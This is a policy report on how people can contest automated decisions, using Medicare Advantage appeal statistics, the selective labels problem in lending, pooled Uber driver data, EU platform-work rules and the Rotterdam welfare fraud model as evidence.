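The EU will soon shift part of the burden of proof for some physical harm. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. That could help a patient injured by faulty scan-reading software. It will not help someone who has only lost a loan or a job, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss.

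### Do people value appeals, and do they use them?

People like having a right to appeal, but perhaps not mainly because it corrects mistakes. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices between imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants were wrongly rejected, and which protections applicants had.

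Offering an appeal to a human made participants about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system. An explanation and the option of a human assessment from the start each added 13 points, and an independent check for bias added 7. Having a human make the decision added 27 points, about as much as cutting the rate of wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

The value participants placed on an appeal hardly changed when the software's error rate was 30% rather than 10%, although three times as many qualified applicants would need a correction. If participants had valued appeals only for correcting errors, they should have wanted them more at the higher rate. They may have seen an appeal as a sign of respect. They may also have doubted that appeals would work in a bad system, or assumed that a company offering one had better software than it admitted.

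The choices were hypothetical, and the appeals required no time or effort from participants. The researchers did not say how often appeals succeeded. An employer could therefore please applicants with an appeal that never changes a decision, so applicants' approval is poor evidence that a procedure corrects errors.

The design of an appeal affects how fair it seems. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) cites an experiment in which people thought a group's division of resources was fairer when they could correct or appeal it. It also cites research showing that people consider an appeal less fair if the original decision-maker hears it. Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which refused borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who did it. A patient who asks a clinic to correct its own doctor's note may have reason to care about who reviews the request as well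 as how and how quickly they do it.

None of these experiments measured whether people with a real grievance would appeal, but an older survey of 519 social media users gives some indication. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports that 230 of them had appealed against a platform's decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who did not appeal did not know how, and others expected no reply. Several who did appeal complained that the platform had told them they could appeal but not how, or had never resolved their case.

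## What do appeal figures say about errors nobody contests?

In the survey of social media users, 245 people had chosen not to appeal, and nobody checked whether the platform's decisions about them were correct. The same gap exists wherever people can appeal. The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that someone formally challenges, and the overturn rate is the share of challenged decisions that are reversed. Neither rate measures how many unchallenged decisions were wrong.

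The best figures come from US health insurance, because the government makes many insurers report how often they deny requests for care. These figures cover decisions made with and without AI, and insurers do not have to separate the two, so nobody can yet use the figures to work out whether AI causes more errors. A bill before Congress would make private Medicare plans report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF.

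### Few patients appeal, and most who do succeed

In June 2026 the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services, published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. The study covers 19 Medicare Advantage insurers' June 2024 decisions on requests for skilled nursing facility care after a hospital stay. These insurers had about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for nursing home care. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed.

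NaviHealth, the contractor that developed nH Predict, handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, the insurers reversed 97%. These figures are not a test of nH Predict, which UnitedHealthcare says does not decide who enters a facility.

Other kinds of care and insurance have very different rates:

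| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage, rehabilitation hospitals, June 2024 | 31% | 43% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% |
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, large insurers, 2025 | Not reported | 67% |
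| Medicaid plans run by large insurers, 2025 | Not reported | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplace, large insurers, 2025 | Not reported | 43% |

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part across all Medicare Advantage services in 2024, and that about 3.6 million of those denials went unchallenged.

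The 67% for 2025 does not show that appeals have become less successful. It leaves out urgent requests, covers only six large insurers, and weights plans by membership rather than by number of appeals. Insurers only had to publish percentages for 2025, so, as KFF points out, an insurer that reports a 0% success rate may have rejected every appeal or received none.

### What the other 820 denials could contain

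Of every 1,000 nursing facility denials in the inspector general's study, patients appealed 180 and insurers reversed 171. Nobody tested the other 820. Suppose that every reversal corrected an error and that the nine denials that survived an appeal were right. If *q* is the share of the 820 that were wrong, then

share of all denials that were wrong = 17.1% + 82% × *q*.

| If this share of the 820 was wrong | This share of all 1,000 was wrong |
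|---|---|
| 0% | 17.1% |
| 10% | 25.3% |
| 50% | 58.1% |
| 95% | 95.0% |
| 100% | 99.1% |

The appeal figures are consistent with opposite assumptions about uncontested denials. A critic who concludes that insurers get 95% of their denials wrong assumes that the uncontested denials were wrong as often as the contested ones. An insurer that thinks patients let correct denials stand assumes that *q* is close to zero.

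The range is 82 percentage points wide because 82% of the denials were not appealed. If patients had appealed 60% of all the denials, the range would shrink to 40 points. For all Medicare Advantage services in 2024, it runs from about 9% to 98%.

The inspector general concluded more cautiously that some patients had been wrongly denied care at first and that the uncontested denials were a concern. *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*, from the Medicare Rights Center, a group that advises patients, goes further and describes "serious deficiencies" in insurers' first decisions. That is a reasonable reading of the 171 reversals, but they account for only a sixth of the denials.

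### Why a reversal may not correct an insurer's mistake

Even the lower end of the range depends on the assumption that every reversal corrected an error. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, disputes that assumption. It says in Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings* that denials can result from missing documents or other administrative problems, and that doctors' offices often supply the missing information when they appeal.

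Suppose a hospital forgets to send the physical therapist's notes, and the insurer denies the request. The hospital appeals and includes the notes, and the insurer approves. The denial was wrong for the patient, who needed the care all along, but it may have been reasonable given the file the insurer had. A better form might have prevented the denial, but a better reviewer or AI system might not have. If two-thirds of the 171 reversals were like this, only 57 corrected a mistake by the insurer, and the lower end of the range falls from 17.1% to 5.7%.

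An insurer may also concede an appeal because fighting it is risky. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's public star rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that if insurers expect few appeals, they may find it easier to concede the ones they get.

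This could help explain why appeals succeed more often in Medicare Advantage than in the Medicaid and marketplace plans, which have no automatic outside review. But it doesn't explain why insurers conceded 95% of appeals over nursing facilities and only 36% of appeals over long-term care hospitals, because the same independent review follows both. Cost may matter, since the average stay in traditional Medicare in 2023 cost $43,000 in a long-term care hospital and $16,000 in a nursing facility, which gives insurers more reason to contest appeals over the hospitals. Their first decisions on nursing facilities may also be worse than those on hospitals.

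For rehabilitation hospitals, the share of appeals that succeeded also varied by insurer, from 14% to 86%, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. A low rate could mean that an insurer's first decisions are good, or that it rarely reverses bad ones.

### Who appeals and who gives up

Patients with strong cases probably appeal more often, and busy doctors are likely to save their effort for appeals they expect to win. If so, uncontested denials are wrong less often than contested ones.

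But many people give up for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* reports on a survey of working-age Americans with private insurance, in which only about half of those who had experienced a denial appealed. Others were unsure whether they had the right to appeal, whether it would help or whom to contact. Patients who appealed a nursing facility denial waited about six days for an answer, and 17% waited ten days or more. A hospital patient, who may be paying a daily charge, might go home instead of waiting, even if the denial was plainly wrong.

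A patient who earns $25,000 a year is also 9 percentage points less likely to appeal than one who earns $100,000, according to a research summary from the Scholars Strategy Network. The study behind it, *Rationing by Inconvenience*, found that patients who underestimated how often appeals succeed were less likely to try. Publishing the overturn rate could therefore change it, by encouraging people with weaker or stronger cases to appeal.

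Medical Economics (2025) describes a study of 51,299 denied claims from 2017 to 2019, in which patients from racial and ethnic minorities were generally less likely than white patients to contest a denial but more likely to win if they did. This may be because they contested only their strongest cases, which would mean that the denials they accepted were more often right. Or insurers may have wrongly denied them more often, leaving many errors among the denials they accepted. *Rationing by Inconvenience*, however, found that Black patients on Medicaid were less likely to win, so a success rate from one group of patients is a poor guide to another.

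Insurers can also influence which denials people contest. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained emails from December 2022 and January 2023 in which UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to flag cases that patients were likely to appeal. One employee said the aim was to make the correct decision early and so avoid an appeal. The subcommittee suspected that the company wanted to fix the denials likely to be appealed, not wrongful denials in general. The emails do not show that the company put the proposal into practice.

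Such a program would make the published figures look better. Suppose it identified 150 of the 171 successful nursing facility appeals in advance, and the insurer approved those requests at once. That would leave 850 denials, 30 appeals and 21 reversals. The appeal rate would fall from 18% to 3.5%, and the overturn rate from 95% to 70%. The 150 patients would get their care sooner, but nothing would change for the 820 who never appealed.

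### What a random sample adds

To find out how many uncontested denials are wrong, someone has to examine them without waiting for a complaint. The HHS Office of Inspector General did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Fifteen of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers listed every denial they had issued in the first week of June 2019. The office randomly selected 250 denials of requests for care and kept the 247 that were eligible for the study.

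Experts in Medicare's rules checked each file. If the answer depended on a medical judgement, a doctor read the patient's records. If that doctor thought the care was necessary, a panel of three doctors had to agree before the denial counted as wrong.

The reviewers estimated that 13.3% of the denials met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval, 8.9% to 19.3%). In one case, an insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such limit, and the panel found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane.

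Some of these errors had causes other than missing documents. One insurer denied a request for Botox to treat incontinence and asked for records of the patient's earlier use of the drug. The doctor had already sent those records with the request.

An error rate of 13% is compatible with the overturn rate above 80% that KFF found for 2019, because patients appealed only 7.5% of denials that year. Of 1,000 denials, they would have contested 75 and won at least 60. If 133 of the 1,000 were wrong and all 60 reversals corrected errors, the other 73 errors were among the 925 denials that nobody contested. The error rate would then be about 80% among contested denials and 8% among the rest.

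The sample also shows how many errors appeals missed. Insurers had reversed every wrong denial in it that someone had appealed, but they reversed only about one in five of all the wrong denials within three months, or 2.8% of all denials. For every 1,000 denials, that leaves 105 patients who were wrongly refused care and whose insurer had not reversed the decision, presumably because nobody had appealed.

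The 13% does not apply to the 2026 study, which covers only one kind of care, five years later. The rate for nursing facilities could be higher or lower, and only a new sample could show which.

### How many files someone would have to read

A useful sample can be small. To estimate an error rate of about 13% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a reviewer needs

1.96² × 0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 174 randomly chosen files.

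The 1.96 sets the confidence level, and 0.87 is the share of denials that are right. The number of files to review is almost the same whether an insurer issues 12,000 denials or 4 million. At an hour per file, one doctor would need about a month.

Greater precision requires many more files. An estimate to within 2 points needs about 1,090 files, and separate estimates to within 5 points for each of the 19 insurers in the 2026 study would need about 3,300 in total. The inspector general's 247 files gave a slightly wider interval than this formula predicts because the reviewers took relatively few files from the insurers with the most denials, to avoid overburdening those insurers.

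If insurers recorded which denials involved AI, a reviewer could sample 174 that did and 174 that didn't. Only a difference of about 7 points or more would be clear, but that is better than the present figures, which don't separate the two groups at all.

CMS, which runs Medicare, examines samples of denials when it audits insurers, but according to the 2022 report, it does not calculate how often those denials are wrong. In 2026 the inspector general recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the type of care and the contractor involved. CMS has not yet implemented this, but it is running a voluntary pilot and expects to start requiring more detailed data in 2027.

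Sampling has weaknesses too. In the 2022 review, one doctor could usually confirm a denial, but three had to agree that it was wrong, which may have made the estimate too low. The estimate could also be too high, because CMS lets insurers use some of their own medical criteria, and its guidance was too vague for the inspector general to tell whether some of the "wrong" denials were allowed. The reviewers also saw only the records insurers gave them. If an AI scribe had added an examination that never happened, and the insurer had relied on it, a doctor who reread the file would probably have agreed with the denial.

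### When the right answer never appears

A doctor can re-examine a denied request for care because the patient's records usually show whether it was needed. A refused loan is harder to check from the file, because the bank's decision depended on whether the applicant would repay, and nobody can find that out if she never got the loan.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is a recorded outcome, such as "repaid" or "defaulted", that researchers use to train or test a predictive model. The labels are selective because they exist only for people who received a particular decision. In the paper's bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him.

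D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company wanted to use past applications to compare an AI system with its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the company could tell from the repayment record who was right. It had no such record for loans that officers had refused and the AI would have approved.

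Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 48 of them default. The bank can accurately report that 92% of its borrowers repay. Its records would be the same whether all 400 refused applicants would have defaulted or all would have repaid. In the first case, the bank made the right decision about 952 applicants, or 95% of them, and in the second, about only 552, or 55%.

The bank has good reason to study its 48 bad loans, because they cost it money and it has a list of them, but it has no list of the good borrowers it turned away. D'Amour points out that the errors a lender can observe mostly hurt the lender, while those it can't mostly hurt the applicant.

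The gap also affects any software trained on the bank's records. If the bank has always refused people with short credit histories, the records contain no examples of such people repaying, so the software cannot learn that some of them would.

### Ways to estimate wrongful refusals, and what they cost

The simplest approach is to assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded income, debts and history. This assumption can be badly wrong if loan officers relied on something that nobody recorded. For example, an officer may have approved only one of two applicants with identical data because her business plan was convincing. Her repayment is then weak evidence that the other applicant would have repaid. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded facts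 leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading tests.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains what researchers can learn with and without this assumption. They can get an exact answer if the recorded data account for who was approved and every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. Otherwise, they can get only a range.

The second condition seldom holds, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), because people whom experts find easy to reject never appear among the labelled cases. Its remedy is to use the experts' agreement as the missing label, for example when officers consistently refuse a certain kind of applicant. This fills the gap with little effort, but a prejudice that all the officers share would enter the training data as if it were a fact.

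Differences in leniency between decision-makers can make more outcomes observable. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, the most lenient judge releases some people whom stricter judges would have detained, and the court can observe whether they return. Lakkaraju and colleagues used the most lenient decision-maker as their point of comparison. This method needs no new experiment, but it provides no outcomes for defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains.

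A randomised trial can measure whether AI changes the number of wrongful refusals. D’Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who developed it for bail decisions. Applied to the bank, it would randomly assign 1,000 applicants to officers working alone and another 1,000 to officers with AI advice. The results might be:

| | Officers alone | Officers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 552 | 704 |
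| Approved and defaulted | 48 | 96 |
| Refused | 400 | 200 |

Because applicants were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would repay. The officers with AI lent to 152 more of these people, so they must have wrongly refused about 152 fewer. The trial measures this difference without identifying who was wrongly refused, but it does not give the total number of wrongful refusals, because nobody knows how many of the remaining 200 would have repaid.

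The trial also shows a conflict of interest between the bank and its applicants. If a default costs the bank four times as much as a lost good customer, the 48 extra defaults outweigh the 152 extra good loans, and the bank would be better off without the AI, though the applicants might well prefer to keep it.

The trial could give the bank only a range for how well the AI would perform if it decided alone. The uncertainty comes from people whom the AI would approve but the officers refused. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by combining the outcomes from both groups of officers, but they can't reduce it to a single figure without further assumptions.

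The most direct remedy is to approve some refused applicants at random and see how many default. If 26% of them would default, the bank could measure that rate to within 5 percentage points with about 296 loans. If it lost €3,000 on each of the 77 defaults and earned €500 on each of the 219 repaid loans, the experiment would cost about €121,500. The borrowers who defaulted would be left with debts and damaged credit records.

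A bank might pay that to find customers it has been missing. An employer could hire a few applicants its software rejected, though it would have to pay each one a salary. A court could hardly release defendants at random after judges had decided they were dangerous. The Home Office would face a similar objection if it granted asylum by lottery. When it refuses someone and sends them home, it may never learn whether they were right to be afraid.

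## Who else could check on behalf of those affected?

The US inspector general found wrongful denials that patients had never contested. It could demand insurers' files, had doctors who could judge them, and started without waiting for a complaint. Few other outside checkers meet all three tests:

| Checker | Gets the evidence? | Can judge it? | Must act without a complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare's independent reviewer | The case file the insurer sends | Usually, for one patient's care | Only after the patient's first appeal |
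| Drivers who pool access requests | Their own data, with gaps | With researchers' help | No |
| Platform workers' representatives in the EU | How the system works, in detail | With an expert | The platform must involve them every two years |
| Defence expert | Whatever prosecutors or a court disclose | Yes | No, and someone has to pay |
| Data protection authority | Can demand it | Yes, if it has enough specialists | It may act, but seldom has to |
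| Journalists | Only what they can obtain | With data specialists | No |
| The affected person's own AI tool | Only what the person has | Unreliably | No |

### When a denial goes to an outsider automatically

Members of private Medicare Advantage plans get one outside check without having to request it. A patient or doctor first asks the insurer to reconsider a denial. For care the patient has not yet had, the insurer must normally answer within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the case is urgent, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan*. If the insurer upholds any part of the denial, it must send the case file to an independent company under contract to CMS. That company has the same time limits.

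C2C Innovative Solutions took over this work from Maximus on 1 May 2026, as LeadingAge's *CMS Shifts MA Plan IRE Contractor from Maximus with May 1 Start* reports. A case still goes to outside review if the insurer misses its deadline. But if the insurer dismisses an appeal without deciding it, for example because it arrived late, the patient must ask for an outside review, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*.

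The prospect of outside review may matter more than the reviews themselves if it makes insurers take first appeals more seriously. But KFF's figures for individual companies don't clearly support this. In 2025, UnitedHealth Group reversed 81% of appealed denials in its Medicaid plans, which have no automatic outside review, while Kaiser Permanente reversed only 40% in its Medicare Advantage plans, where outside review is automatic.

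The reviewer also sees very few cases. Of every 1,000 nursing facility denials in the inspector general's study, only nine reached the outside reviewer, mainly because 820 patients never made the first appeal. CMS could remove the requirement that patients appeal first and forward every denial, but Medicare Advantage insurers issue about four million a year, so forwarding a random sample would cost far less.

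Independent reviewers can also be wrong. Dolores Millam, whose insurer stopped paying for her nursing home while she recovered from a broken leg, lost before an outside body and won only before a judge. FAH (2024), a hospital trade association, asked CMS in a letter to remind Maximus, the previous reviewer, that private plans must provide basic benefits on the same criteria as traditional Medicare. Hospitals are not neutral, since they earn more when insurers approve care. Still, a reviewer who applied an insurer's stricter criteria would repeat the insurer's mistake, and the patient would probably not know which criteria to object to.

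### What 258 Uber drivers learned by pooling their data

In 2023 Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in the UK, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately with each trip. It stopped showing fares in drivers' weekly reports, and it bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. A driver who suspected Uber was keeping more of each fare could not check from the reports or by asking passengers, but the fares were in the data Uber sends to drivers who use their right of access.

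*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) combined the answers to 258 drivers' access requests, which covered 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, made the requests with the drivers' authorisation. Each answer arrived as 40 to 45 files. No trip number linked payments to journeys, so the researchers matched them by time. The fare field no longer showed what passengers had paid in the year before dynamic pricing, when a comparison would have been most useful.

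Uber's average share of fares remained stable at about 25%, as the company had said, but the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. It also tended to keep a larger share of higher fares, which does not show up in an average of percentages. If Uber keeps none of a £10 fare and half of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it has kept £20 out of £50, or 40%.

If waiting time counts as work, drivers' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and before expenses such as fuel, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Uber counts only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger, and by that definition pay fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91. Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

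These drivers volunteered, and those with complaints may have been more likely to volunteer. They were a tiny fraction of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK. The study cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes, and some drivers blamed lower pay on a sharp rise in recruitment. The figures for Uber's share are more reliable because they come from the company's own records of each trip.

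Pooling drivers' data takes an organisation that can persuade them to take part, chase late answers and analyse thousands of files. The drivers' union ADCU says in *Do you work for Uber or UberEats and live in the UK* that individual drivers who ask for their data face delays and get incomplete answers, and it invites them to join one large request instead. Rejected job applicants would find a joint request harder to arrange, because they don't know who else applied.

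### Workers' representatives and the Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, would give some workers' representatives much of this information without their having to ask. It covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Before a platform introduces or changes an automated system that affects working conditions, it must tell the representatives which data the system uses, how much the main factors count, and why it might suspend someone or refuse to pay them.

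The platform must also evaluate the effects of the system's decisions at least every two years, involve the representatives in the evaluation, and send them the results. This meets the third test, because the check happens even if no worker complains. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps to prevent it, by changing the system or dropping it if necessary. The employees who oversee the system must have authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

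Representatives who need technical help may bring in an expert of their choice. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, as long as the cost is proportionate. Such help could have spared Worker Info Exchange much of its effort in the British study, but the directive doesn't apply in the UK because it has left the EU.

However, the directive gives the right to a paid expert only to representatives of employees. Representatives of self-employed people can receive the information and request reviews of decisions, but the article that gives them those rights leaves out the expert. The directive tries to reduce the number of people in this position by presuming that anyone whose work is controlled by the platform is an employee, unless the platform proves otherwise.

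Individual workers also gain rights. A human must make any decision to suspend or remove an account, and the worker must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker or a representative asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to answer. Many workers may need a review. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas in which nearly a third of platform workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

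Most of this is not yet law where the workers live. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had partly complied. Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three compliant countries the day before the deadline. They add that France had said it would be late and that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

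If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, the European Commission can take it to court, and the court can fine it. In the meantime, a driver in Berlin generally cannot rely on the directive against Uber, because an EU directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company.

### Collective lawsuits

Unions have sometimes won without such a law. In Bologna in 2020, Italian unions challenged the system that Deliveroo used to allocate shifts. Riders with better reliability scores could book first, and the system lowered the score of anyone who missed a booked shift without cancelling in time. The court found this discriminatory because it treated riders who were ill or on strike like riders who had simply not turned up. Because the unions could challenge the rule directly, they did not have to find a rider who could prove how much work they had lost.

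Consumer bodies can also act on behalf of those affected. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that Germany's federation of consumer organisations could sue Meta over alleged breaches of data protection law without instructions from any particular user. That helps when the people affected don't know what has happened to them, though the organisation still has to find out.

Drivers are now using what they have learned to seek a remedy. In September 2026 an arm of Worker Info Exchange sued Uber in Amsterdam, mainly on behalf of drivers in the UK and the Netherlands. It alleges that Uber's pay system makes unlawful automated decisions and that the company trained the system on drivers' data without a legal basis. Uber "categorically rejected" the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

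Innsworth Capital, which invests in lawsuits, is paying for the case, according to Litigation Finance Insider's *Innsworth funds landmark European challenge to Uber’s algorithmic pay systems*. Such funders usually take a share of any compensation. A claim for 100,000 drivers who each lost £1,000 could be worth £100 million, which would interest an investor. Investors probably would not be interested in a claim for 40 asylum seekers whose interviews a program summarised badly, even though each may have far more at stake than a driver.

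### Experts for the defence

A defendant who wants to challenge a facial recognition search may win access to the candidates' photos and still need an expert to interpret them. Most defendants cannot afford one. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the US Supreme Court required states to provide a psychiatrist when a poor defendant's sanity is likely to be a significant issue at trial. Courts disagree about how far that principle extends to other experts, so a public defender may have to persuade a judge that a software expert is necessary before knowing what the expert would find.

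Some public defenders employ their own specialists. The Legal Aid Society in New York, which represents people who cannot pay for a lawyer, has a digital forensics unit. A permanent team can use what it learns about a program in many cases. If examining a program costs $20,000, that is too much to spend on one minor theft case, but spread across 50 cases it comes to $400 each.

A protective order can undo much of this advantage. If a judge lets an expert inspect a company's code but forbids her to use her findings in other cases, the next defendant has to pay for the same inspection and may first have to win the same argument. Judges could instead allow the expert to report a fault to other courts under the same secrecy terms.

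### Regulators and ombudsmen

A regulator can demand records that a driver or defendant would have to sue for. The case that led to the largest penalty so far for automated decisions about workers began in 2020, when a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the Dutch data protection authority investigated with its French counterpart. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber nearly €825 million, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). It found that Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings, without human involvement.

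Uber will appeal the fine, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The fine came six years after the complaint, and fines go to the state, so a driver who lost a year's income has to claim compensation separately. European data protection authorities can also open investigations on their own initiative, but they already have thousands of complaints to handle, and this case needed people who had noticed the problem and an organisation to collect their accounts.

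An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about public bodies, can also examine a whole scheme. Australia's did so early in Robodebt, a scheme in which the government calculated debts by averaging people's yearly incomes. The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients, but did not question whether averaging was lawful. The scheme continued for more than two years. The royal commission later found that the departments responsible had set out to mislead and impede the Ombudsman. The power to demand evidence is therefore less useful if an ombudsman cannot tell when an agency is withholding it.

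Article 77 of the EU's AI Act lets authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, demand the documentation for a high-risk system. If the documents aren't enough to tell whether someone's rights were breached, these authorities can ask for a technical test. The rules that make hiring and benefits systems high-risk don't start until December 2027.

### How journalists tested Rotterdam's fraud model

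From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning program to decide which welfare recipients to investigate. The program gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 recipients a risk score, and those with high scores could face questions about their bank statements or a home visit. They had no way to find out why the program had picked them.

The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* published an investigation of the program in 2023. The reporters had requested the program under freedom of information law. Rotterdam released the code, and the files turned out to contain the training data, without names. The model was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations and used 315 items of information about each person, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' impressions.

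With the model and the data, the reporters could calculate scores themselves. They took a typical recipient, changed one characteristic and recorded the effect on the score. They also built fuller profiles, such as a single mother, because in real life several characteristics tend to change together. Being a woman, a parent, young or not fluent in Dutch raised a person's score.

The reporters also found faults that nobody could have detected from the scores alone. Caseworkers could write comments about a recipient, but for some comment fields the model registered only whether a comment existed. Praise for someone's efforts to find work could therefore affect the score in the same way as doubts about those efforts.

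This investigation could show how the model treated groups of people, but not that the city had been wrong to investigate any particular woman, who might have broken the rules whatever her score. It also came too late to protect anyone, because the city had stopped using the model in 2021, the year Rotterdam's audit office warned that it could produce biased results. The audit office did not need a complaint or a freedom of information request to examine the model, and many cities have a similar body that could do the same.

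Rotterdam was unusually open, and many other European agencies refused the reporters' requests. Amsterdam later gave Lighthouse, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* access to a model that it had tried to make fair. In early tests, the model had wrongly flagged foreign nationals more often than Dutch ones. The city adjusted the model, but in a live trial in 2023 it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead, and the city abandoned it. A council that included benefit recipients had opposed the project before the trial. Its members could ask why the city wanted to score people like them at all, even though they could not test the model.

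### AI tools that write appeals

An affected person can also use AI to check a decision, or at least to contest it. Several American companies offer programs that write insurance appeals. The patient uploads the denial letter and answers questions about her illness. The program identifies the insurer's reason for the denial, checks whether it conflicts with the policy or medical research, and drafts a letter for her to sign. Counterforce Health's tool is free for patients, and Claimable charges about $40 per appeal.

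Many people ask a chatbot. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT receives between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, including questions about choosing a plan and disputes over claims.

Claimable has said that about 80% of its appeals succeed. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about the same share of all appealed denials in 2024, and most of those appeals were presumably made without such a tool. In the Affordable Care Act marketplace, large insurers reversed fewer than half in 2025, so an 80% success rate there would be much higher than usual. These comparisons are weak evidence of whether the tool helps, because the company chooses which kinds of denial it handles. A fair test would offer the tool to a random half of patients with a new denial and count how many in each half eventually got the care.

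Such a trial might show that the tool helps mainly by getting people to appeal at all, because it can write a competent letter in minutes. It can do much less about missing evidence. For example, if the insurer used a prediction that it did not disclose, the letter cannot rebut that prediction.

### What happens when everyone appeals

Easier appeals would also add to the work of the people who decide them. If 82 of the 820 uncontested denials among the 1,000 nursing facility denials were wrong, and a free tool led all 820 patients to appeal, reviewers would read ten of these appeals, on average, to find each error. At an hour per file, correcting the 82 would take 820 hours. Spending that time to get 82 people the care they need is reasonable, but only if the insurer hires more reviewers. Otherwise, patients with good cases would wait in the same queue as everyone else.

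A queue of disputes can grow quickly. Since 2022, American doctors and insurers have been able to take certain billing disagreements to an arbitrator. The government expected about 17,000 disputes a year but received nearly 1.5 million in 2024, many of them filed in bulk by a few large companies. By then, arbitrators had struggled with backlogs for years. These were businesses with money at stake, and AI did not cause the surge, but patients with automated tools could produce a similar one.

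Insurers may respond by using AI to read the appeals. That could speed up simple cases, such as those where the patient has now supplied a missing document. But the reviewer might see only one program's summary of a letter another program wrote, and either program could leave out an important fact, such as a fall the patient had last week. Insurers might also add forms or identity checks to discourage bulk appeals, which would be hardest on people who have no AI to help with them.

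### Who checks the affected person's AI?

A patient who could not judge the insurer's software may also be unable to judge the software she uses to write her appeal. Suppose it drafts a letter stating that she tried a cheaper drug for six months and citing two studies in favour of the treatment she wants. She knows whether she took the drug, but she probably can't tell whether the studies exist or support her case. If the insurer finds that one is invented, it may doubt the rest of the letter.

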